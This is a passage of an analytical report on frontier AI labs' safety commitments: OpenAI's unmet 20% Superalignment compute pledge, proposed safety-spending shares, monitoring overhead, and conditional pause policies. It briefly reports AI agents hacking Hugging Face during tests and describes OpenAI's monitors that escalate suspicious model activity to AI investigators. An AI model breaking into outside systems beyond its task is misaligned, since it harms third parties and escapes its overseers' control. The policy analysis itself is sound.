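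The team got its chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

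One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The researchers therefore couldn't show that a particular refusal broke the promise, since an executive could always say the chips would come later.

Internal politics may also have worsened the team's shortage of compute. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them thought the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while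 another said it had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage began before November, the falling-out cannot fully explain it.

In December the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

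Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation days later. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and promised to keep raising the standard of OpenAI's safety work. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to control future ones.

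That may be a defensible research strategy, since a company can learn in a year that an approach is less promising than it hoped. A team of 25 might also struggle to make good use of a fifth of the company's chips, but OpenAI refused this team's requests for more compute, so a lack of demand doesn't explain the shortfall. If executives had concluded that the work no longer deserved 20%, they could have announced a smaller share and explained why.

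### OpenAI's answer to the senators

The Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published a letter dated July 22 in which he and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps the company was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was actually dedicating.

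The senators' questions were sensible, but they made it easy for OpenAI to avoid a full answer. They left out the words "secured to date", replaced superintelligence alignment with the much wider subject of AI safety, and asked for a number only if the answer was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered yes on July 31. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports his assurance that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. He did not say how much compute those efforts had used.

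The next day, Altman wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon had specified the resources OpenAI "had secured". Altman did not, so his version sounds like a pledge of 20% of all the company's compute.

OpenAI has a fair point about the team, because its original announcement said that many teams would contribute. Chips used elsewhere for superintelligence alignment should therefore count. But the announcement does not support counting all safety work. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice is useful, but it belongs to the existing work that OpenAI had set apart from the new effort. Counting it would let the company approach 20% partly by relabelling work it was already doing.

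### The 1–2% figure

Kahn's sources said how much compute the team had not received, but did not estimate how much it did receive. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an estimate nearly two years later, in a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they had obtained memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, recorded what they saw as deceptions by Altman.

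Four people who worked on or closely with the Superalignment team told Farrow and Marantz that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The newsletter writer thezvi quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16* and considers the promise "massively broken". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that this was why the team got poor chips, but did not give a different percentage in its denial.

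The age of the chips matters because 20% of a company's compute could mean 20% of its chips or 20% of its computing power. If a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one, together they do as much work as 200 old chips. A team with 20 old chips then has 20% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power. OpenAI never specified which it meant. It could also argue that a promise about compute secured by July 2023 naturally refers to older chips, though that would not explain why the team got the worst of them.

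According to the *New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's letter. If she meant a fifth of the whole fleet every year, many people would have agreed with her. But giving up 5% of the 2023 fleet would not have been hard for a company whose capacity was tripling. Her answer suggests that at least one senior executive thought OpenAI had promised a large amount and did not expect to deliver it. This is a second-hand report of a private conversation, so it should not be given too much weight.

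Leike also told the reporters that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Farrow and Marantz estimate that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. OpenAI therefore got much of the benefit in 2023, when the pledge persuaded alignment researchers to stay, and could put off most of the cost.

### What outsiders can and cannot establish

| Source | What it reports | Whose compute | OpenAI's response |
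|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, May 2024 | Nothing close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | The Superalignment team's | Did not comment |
| Kwon and Altman, summer 2024 | OpenAI is upholding the commitment | All safety efforts | This is OpenAI's own position |
| Farrow and Marantz, April 2026 | 1–2% of the company's compute, mostly on old chips | The Superalignment team's | Denies reserving better hardware for profitable work |

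The evidence that the team got far less than 20% is strong. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and the *Fortune* and *New Yorker* sources may overlap, so they cannot be counted as ten independent accounts. Some witnesses may also resent how OpenAI treated the team. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and those who spoke anonymously to Kahn feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI could have answered them in 2024 by publishing the team's usage, but instead argued about which teams the pledge covered.

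An allocation of 1–2% would have fallen short even under the least generous reading of the pledge, unless most of the compute was due later or other teams made up the difference. In the illustrative fleet of 100 units, 1–2% is one or two units in the first year, compared with 20 for a fifth of the fleet and five under the least generous reading. The gap narrows if the fleet grows steadily during the year instead of jumping at the end, because 1–2% of a larger fleet is more compute. On that assumption, the team would have received between 1.4 and 2.7 unit-years over its ten months, compared with about 4.2 under the least generous reading.

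It is much harder to say whether OpenAI as a whole has kept its promise. On Friar's figures, a fifth of the 2023 fleet is 0.04 gigawatts. Running that capacity for four years would take 0.16 gigawatt-years, which the 2025 fleet could supply in about 31 days. If the promise was for only a fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years, the 2025 fleet could supply it in about eight days. These estimates assume the 2023 figure is the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so they would rise if OpenAI had already contracted for much more. Even so, OpenAI could quite plausibly have met a narrow version of the pledge by now without the public noticing.

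Using most of the compute late could be reasonable. If Amodei is right about how little researchers could learn from the models of 2023, an experiment on a 2026 model may well be more useful. But OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within the same four years, and a team that receives most of its chips in the final year has little time to act on what it learns. The company also did not say in 2023 that it planned to wait.

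Outsiders currently don't know how much computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, including what it had on order, or how much it has since used on each project it counts toward the pledge. OpenAI would have to publish both figures to settle the question.

### Applying the five questions

In the announcement, OpenAI said little about when it would have to provide the chips. It gave a period of four years but no schedule within it, so there was no quarterly or annual minimum that OpenAI could miss.

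OpenAI pledged a percentage of its compute without giving a usable baseline. It did not publish the size of its 2023 fleet, choose a unit such as chip-hours, or define which research would qualify. The missing definition has become more important as safety work has grown. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity. That figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. However, monitoring is a safety effort, so OpenAI could count it toward the pledge under Altman's broad wording, even though most of it is routine operation rather than research into superintelligence.

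Nobody outside OpenAI had the job of checking whether it kept the pledge. Nobody inside was named to control the reserved chips, and the executives who decided on the team's requests also had products to run. Sutskever's standing was a poor substitute for such a person because he lost it when he fell out with Altman. OpenAI seems to have kept much the same system. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and that people working on anything other than language models often got too little or nothing. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research accounted for most of the company's compute. Even if he is right, "long-term research" includes work to make models more capable, so we can't tell from his answer how much compute went to safety.

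OpenAI set no penalty for breaking its pledge. It drew bad publicity and awkward questions from the Senate, and lost two prominent scientists, but none of this obliged it to provide the promised compute. By contrast, according to Kahn, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back the shares of former employees who criticised the company, until public anger led Altman to promise a change. He said OpenAI had never enforced the clause.

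The announcement also had no procedure for changing the terms. To broaden the pledge from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, OpenAI could have announced the change, explained it and given researchers time to object. Altman instead presented the broader promise as what OpenAI had said all along. By the spring of 2026 he was vaguer still. According to Tech Brew, he told the *New Yorker* that the company would "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, and OpenAI has not committed to publishing an account of the compute by then.

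## How much labs spend on safety and what a fixed share would count

Three months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment, a group of prominent scientists asked all the major AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. Labs appear to spend far less. By an outside count in 2026, safety staff made up about 3% of the workforce at four leading labs, and Anthropic put safety at 6% of its research compute. Both figures depend heavily on what counts as safety, as would any target a lab promised to meet.

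### The one-third proposal

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) starts from the estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. The paper first came out in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain, and *Science* published a later version in May 2024. Insurance Journal (2023) counted three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and a Nobel laureate among the authors.

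Bengio and his co-authors' main argument for a large dedicated budget is that ordinary progress in AI will not solve the safety problems along the way. Training a model with more compute can make it more capable, but only some kinds of reliability improve as models grow. Others stay the same or get worse, and stronger models are better at producing false answers that fool the people checking them. A company without a solution must either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind a rival that accepts the risk. The researchers admitted they did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time, but they expected more effort to help because few people had yet worked on many of them.

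They do not explain why they chose a third rather than a fifth or a half. They call this share comparable to spending on capabilities, although the remaining two thirds would be twice as large. Nobody had estimated what the research would cost, so the figure makes most sense as a demand that safety become one of a lab's main activities.

The money would go to nine kinds of research. Some are narrow, such as working out what happens inside a model or testing whether it fakes good behaviour. Others are broad, such as reducing bias or building defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A lab that sells security software could therefore claim some of its product development as safety spending.

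TIME noted that the paper's recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. Stuart Russell, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that the paper called for strict regulation, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". But the paper attached no deadline, auditor or penalty to the one-third share.

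### Proposals from 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed plan in August 2026, titled *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests that the government require labs to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and at least 70% on serving outside customers. The plan would start with a pilot of 5–20% for safety. A lab could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits. The group assumes the government would enforce its proposals but thinks an agreement between companies could plausibly work for some of them.

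A quarter of all compute can be more than a third of R&D, because the total includes the compute that customers use. If a lab used 70 of every 100 units of compute to serve customers and 25 for safety, only 5 would remain for making models more capable, and safety would get five sixths of the compute that did not go to customers. Under the one-third proposal, a lab could spend twice as much on its other R&D as on safety.

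Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, asked for a multiple of current resources instead of a fixed share. On December 4, 2026, companies and academics published principles for AI development at an event hosted by King Charles. Hassabis said at the event that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He did not say who should provide them or by when. Ten times the 2026 safety staff count would be about 3,700 people, a third of the workforce at the four labs. Ten times Anthropic's compute figure would be 60% of its research compute, so a tenfold increase would take a much larger share of compute than of staff.

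### What labs spend now

The staff count comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. A Bloomberg columnist asked the firm to investigate after the labs declined to provide figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mint published the results.

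The method could undercount or overcount safety staff. It misses people who do not describe their work online, and it may miss engineers who spend half their time on safety. But Glass.ai defined safety broadly, covering security and users' mental health as well as alignment, and it considered temporary fellows and people who had only taken part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the estimate of 119 people there "materially understates" the true number. That may well be right, but none of the three companies gave its own number.

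Headcount is also a poor guide to how much compute goes to safety, which Anthropic began to report in September. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. The figure was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

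Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a figure at all, but a single week is a small sample. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the company relied on best-effort labels. Anthropic also told investors that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which suggests that it does not yet keep the accounts an auditor would need. But in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor measures such as this one.

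Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had shifted 5–10% of its computing resources from training toward safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the total share that safety now receives. If safety had 2% before, it would now have 7–12%, and if it had 10%, it would now have 15–20%. It is also unclear how much of the shifted compute went to research.

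The labs have given much less to outside researchers. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in creating the AI Safety Fund, which started with just over $10 million. MPost's *AI Companies Should Spend 30% of Their Funding on R&D in Safety* reports that the fund was meant mainly for new ways of testing models for dangerous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group behind the fund, still listed it among its initiatives in 2026. NIH spent about twice the fund's starting amount on the ethics of genetics in 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. The fund's initial $10 million was about a quarter of one percent of that, and Anthropic was only one of its donors.

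### Is monitoring research?

OpenAI's new monitoring system illustrates why these shares are hard to interpret. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* describes inexpensive detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token. The detectors pass suspicious cases to increasingly capable AI agents, which investigate and decide what to do. In August OpenAI required this monitoring for certain training and tests of its stronger models, and for all use of a model called Astra.

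OpenAI's safety monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity being monitored, which is easily mistaken for a fifth of the company's total compute. Xataka's headline refers to companies devoting "20% of their resources" to alignment, although the article explains that OpenAI is not spending 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on it. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute.

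Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve customers, 35 to make models more capable, 7 to study alignment, and 8 on projects that improve safety and capability about equally. The last three uses make up 50 units of research. Monitoring all of it at a 20% overhead takes the remaining 10 units. The lab's safety share then depends on which work counts and what it is a share of:

| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research and monitoring compute |
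|---|---|---|
| Alignment studies | 7% | 12% |
| Alignment studies and monitoring | 17% | 28% |
| All of these and the mixed projects | 25% | 42% |

The lab could truthfully report anything from 7% to 42% without changing how it uses its chips. It would fall far short of a one-third target under the narrowest definition and comfortably exceed it under the widest.

Running a monitor is mostly an operating cost. An electric utility does not count the wages of its control-room operators as research, even though the plant would be dangerous without them. Designing a better monitor is research, and so is studying the incidents it catches. A lab could reasonably report both types of spending but should list them separately.

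If a lab counts monitoring toward a safety target, it can also raise its share by doing more dangerous work. Suppose the lab in the example takes 12 units away from customers and uses 10 for capability research and 2 to monitor that research. The share for alignment research and monitoring rises from 17% to 19%, although the lab has added no alignment research and is building stronger models faster.

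OpenAI's 5–10% shift may raise the same problem. Chen said the company now monitors all its training runs. Gan cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If monitoring covered all of that work and added 20%, it would use compute equal to 10% of the company's total, enough to account for the whole shift. OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so this is only a possibility. Journalists have also struggled with the distinction. Soni described Anthropic's 6% and 12% as safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the same figures "safety monitoring".

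### Safety work that makes models more capable

Even without monitoring, it can be hard to separate safety research from the rest of a lab's work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might prevent accidents, but it also improves the product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two.

Better scores on safety benchmarks do not show whether a lab has made progress on safety or on general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave many models a general capability score based on standard tests, then checked how closely it tracked their scores on safety benchmarks. For many of the safety benchmarks, the two rose together. This is unsurprising for a test of truthfulness, for example, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements. A lab could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores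 as safety progress. Other benchmarks did not follow capability in this way, so measuring safety is still worthwhile if the tests are chosen carefully.

Counting publications raises a similar difficulty. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, collected the titles of labs' research outputs and had an AI model estimate whether each was about safety. This method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it favors titles that contain the word "safety" and counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project. The analysis also warns that the labs' lists are not directly comparable, because Google DeepMind's is an index of papers, whereas the others include posts chosen for a company website.

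The AI Futures Project would require labs to publish all results from the reserved compute, along with most of the code, so that no one would have to decide which research counts as safety. A lab could still use the compute to develop a more capable model, but it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would only need to check that the lab had published the work, and they would have access to the original records to see what it had left out.

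This is a clever solution to relabelling, but it could make the research less useful. A lab will not want to run published experiments on its best models if they would reveal how it built them, and those are the models that most need study. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and appeal to auditors to withhold more. It also suggests starting at about 5% of compute, so little would be lost if labs spent it all on capabilities, and raising the minimum once the rules worked.

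### What a larger share would buy

A fixed share rises with the budget, as the genome project's ethics funding did, which is a clear advantage in a fast-growing industry. According to Gan, Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. A team with a fixed 10% of that budget would have seen its funding rise from $139 million to $556 million a quarter without asking an executive for more. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had to make their case every quarter and would have been much better off with such a rule.

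But four times the money does not produce four times the knowledge. Gan's model of a lab assumes that half of its safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers learn from studying the models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. If the lab starts with a safety share of 5% and moves to a share *s*, the speed of learning is multiplied by

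½ + ½√(*s* / 5%).

Doubling the share to 10% makes learning about a fifth faster. Raising it to a third, nearly seven times the original share, makes learning only 79% faster. Gan chose this relationship for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one, but some decline in returns seems very likely.

A shortage of good researchers is one reason for such a decline. A third of Anthropic's 2025 training bill would have been almost $1.4 billion, or more than $11 million for each of the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai identified. Few people could put that much money to good use at short notice. The shortage may matter less now that AI systems can run experiments, and they already do some of Anthropic's safety research, as its 12% figure shows. But people still have to decide which experiments are worth running and check that the AI has done them honestly, especially when the experiments study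 AI systems that deceive people.

A larger safety share would also slow capability research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if a lab raises safety from 6% to a third of its research compute without reassigning any researchers, compute for capabilities falls by 29% but progress slows by only about 14%. If the lab also moves the same proportion of its researchers, progress slows by 29%. A promise about a budget, which covers both staff and chips, could therefore slow a lab about twice as much as a promise about compute alone. Companies worried about competitors will see this as a reason to refuse, while people who want AI development to slow down will see it as a benefit.

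Safety compute could instead come from customers, and Gan's paper mainly compares what would be lost by taking it from each source. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. Gan finds that the compute should come from research if research already uses more than 64% of a lab's compute, at least for a lab that otherwise matches his baseline. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which points toward cutting capability research. But that 73% includes compute for free users, so the true research share could be below 64%.

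Gan also questions whether the share should stay fixed. He starts from the AI Futures Project's assumed 75% chance of catastrophe and simulates a period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. A constant safety share of about 15%, taken from service to customers, lowers the risk to 58%. For the same loss of service, the lab could give safety 26% for the first three tenths of the period, then go back to 5%. That lowers the risk to 52%, because what researchers learn early protects against every later danger.

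These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The case for early spending depends on safety knowledge remaining useful as AI models become more capable. Amodei's view that researchers could have learned little from the weak models of 2023 suggests that early knowledge does not always remain useful. If stronger models are much better to study, a lab should save more of its effort for later, and Gan's analysis allows for that exception.

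### Floors, funds and safety tests

A lab could promise a fixed amount instead of a share. "At least $500 million a year" is easier to check than "at least 10%" because nobody has to agree on the size of the total budget, though both promises still require agreement on what counts as safety. A fixed amount also protects researchers if the lab's revenue falls. But if compute spending doubles every six months, as Anthropic's recently did, an amount that starts at 10% of the budget will be 2.5% a year later. A lab could avoid this by promising the larger of the fixed amount and the share.

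A lab that chooses its own safety projects can also avoid awkward questions, a weakness that an independent fund would address. Labs would pay into the fund, and outsiders would choose the research and publish the results, much as they do at the Health Effects Institute, which is funded by carmakers and the EPA. Outsiders would also have less reason to pass off product development as safety research. But the most important experiments may need unreleased models and thousands of chips, which money alone cannot buy from an unwilling lab. An AI fund would have to guarantee access as well as grants, and labs would probably resist because this could expose their most valuable secrets.

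The other main alternative is to base the rule on results, so that a lab may build a stronger model only after showing that it can control the current one. OpenAI gave a similar reason for slowing its training in August, writing that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the risks. IFP, a Washington think tank, combines this approach with an earmark. It would set danger thresholds for AI research done by AI. Only after crossing a threshold would a lab face incentives to move resources from the risky research to either safety work or serving customers and developing new applications.

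A rule based on results rewards a lab for solving a problem cheaply, which a spending target does not. It also focuses attention on the most dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project points out that if capability research is limited to a constant share of compute, most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak, when a delay is worth less. The project would eventually prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. Its example limit is 1% a month, which is extraordinarily high. If three labs each ran that risk independently for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%.

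Nobody knows how to measure such a risk accurately. An auditor can count chip-hours, but two competent assessors might give risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and companies would press them for the lower one. A monthly ceiling also gives labs little reason to pay for research that may take years to help. A guaranteed share supports that kind of work better, even if some of the money is wasted, so the two rules could work well together. The AI Futures Project expects the 5–20% safety minimum to do the most direct good of the pilots it recommends. It also argues for starting early because the rules on what labs must publish still need to be worked out.

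## Promises to pause training and the delays of 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to build stronger models only when it had the safeguards to control them. This was the first conditional pause adopted by a frontier lab, meaning a promise to stop training or release if a stated danger appears before stated safeguards are ready. Anthropic dropped the central part of the promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping would do no good while rivals carried on. Yet that summer, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and much of their other work continued.

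### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic called its promise the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), the company took the idea from biosafety standards in American laboratories, which become stricter as the organisms become more dangerous. Anthropic likewise assigned safety levels to its models. A model that reached a capability threshold needed additional safeguards, which the policy specified.

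*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When a model did, Anthropic had to guard its weights more closely against theft and block dangerous answers. If the company was not ready to do so, it had to take temporary measures, such as weakening the model or postponing its release. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was adequate.

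In the first version, Anthropic promised to run tests every three months to find out when a model was approaching a threshold. It would also test whenever a model's effective compute (the compute used, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold.

Anthropic's policy was far more specific than OpenAI's compute pledge of the same year. It defined a trigger and made the resulting duty fairly clear. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and it faced no penalty for a breach except embarrassment. Its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the main decisions, and its board could amend the policy.

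TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar promises and eventually lead to binding regulation. Competitors did follow, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of them had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver had conditions only for deployment, so they had not promised to stop training a model that was already dangerous inside the company.

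Anthropic had to apply its policy under pressure in February 2025. Its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei described even this delay as painful, according to Infobae.

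Anthropic gave up much more before it had any policy. In the summer of 2022, it finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. So a company can restrain itself without a written rule if its leaders are worried enough, but outsiders then can't predict when it will.

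In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier it had amended the policy so that its security standard no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle the weights. The change may have been realistic, since insiders are very hard to stop, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to do so. Anthropic announced no training pause under the policy before it dropped the promise.

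### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to stop training if a model's abilities advanced faster than the required safeguards. It also turned many of the safeguards Anthropic would need for more dangerous models into public goals, which the company could miss without having to stop, or into recommendations for the whole industry.

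Anthropic kept its capability thresholds, testing, and the protections it already applied to its models. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It kept a much narrower duty to delay development, which applies only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant.

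Anthropic may rarely have to act on this duty. The leading US companies are so close together that executives could nearly always find reason to doubt that Anthropic was ahead. If three labs adopted the same rule and each thought it was level with the others, none would have to stop, however dangerous their models had become.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Suppose three labs together create a 6% chance of catastrophe, with 1 percentage point coming from the most careful lab and 5 from the other two. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 5%. But its customers and researchers may move to the other labs, which would then have more money and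 no careful competitor to keep up with. If this pushes their combined risk above 6%, the halt has made catastrophe more likely.

The argument therefore depends on how rivals respond, and it is somewhat at odds with Amodei's claim that competitors copy Anthropic's responsible practices. If he is right, some rivals might copy a pause too. Kaplan could reply that a pause requires giving up far more than most of the practices they have copied. That is true, but it means that whether rivals would pause depends on how much they are willing to give up.

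Critics objected that such a promise matters most when competition is fierce, which is also when the new conditions release Anthropic from it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had a different concern. He told TIME that without fixed thresholds to force a decision, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. *Tech Trenches*, a software engineer's blog, made a blunter complaint in June about an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the engineer recalls describing it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

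Kaplan gives a good reason for refusing to stop indefinitely, but it is a much weaker argument against a pause of a few weeks, which gives customers and researchers little time to leave. The old policy could have led to a short pause or an indefinite one, since it set no limit on how long the safeguards might take.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its own safety rule if rivals do not follow a comparable one. Anthropic's policy already had one in 2024, in a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 conditions go further, because Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is behind, even if the leading company has excellent safeguards.

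OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and even during development for those at the "Critical" level. A narrower clause in Version 2, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

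Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them, and says the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to stay more careful than the least careful company or to tell the public when it relaxes a rule.

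OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's helps prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with one lab at 9 and another at 6. If the first lab dropped to 7, the second could not use that as an excuse to go lower. But a third company at 1 would let both labs fall to 2, provided they could persuade themselves that this added little to the overall risk. The protection therefore depends on the safeguards of the weakest company that anyone counts as a competitor.

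All three companies decide for themselves whether the conditions have been met. An outsider could check OpenAI's public announcement against what is known about the rival, but could not easily tell whether Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their company is ahead.

### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI came close to carrying out a conditional pause in August 2026. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI acted on preliminary evaluations, before it had proof that Astra was dangerous, which is sensible when the tests are uncertain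 and the model can already do harm inside the company.

OpenAI's other measures followed the July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed this work piece by piece and let some of it resume under new controls.

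On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Labs often use it to teach models to write software or carry out long projects. OpenAI's largest planned run of this type remained on hold, with no start date. The company continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported, and said it was using them to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models were aligned.

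OpenAI did not say who ordered the two-week pause. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for its products, accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

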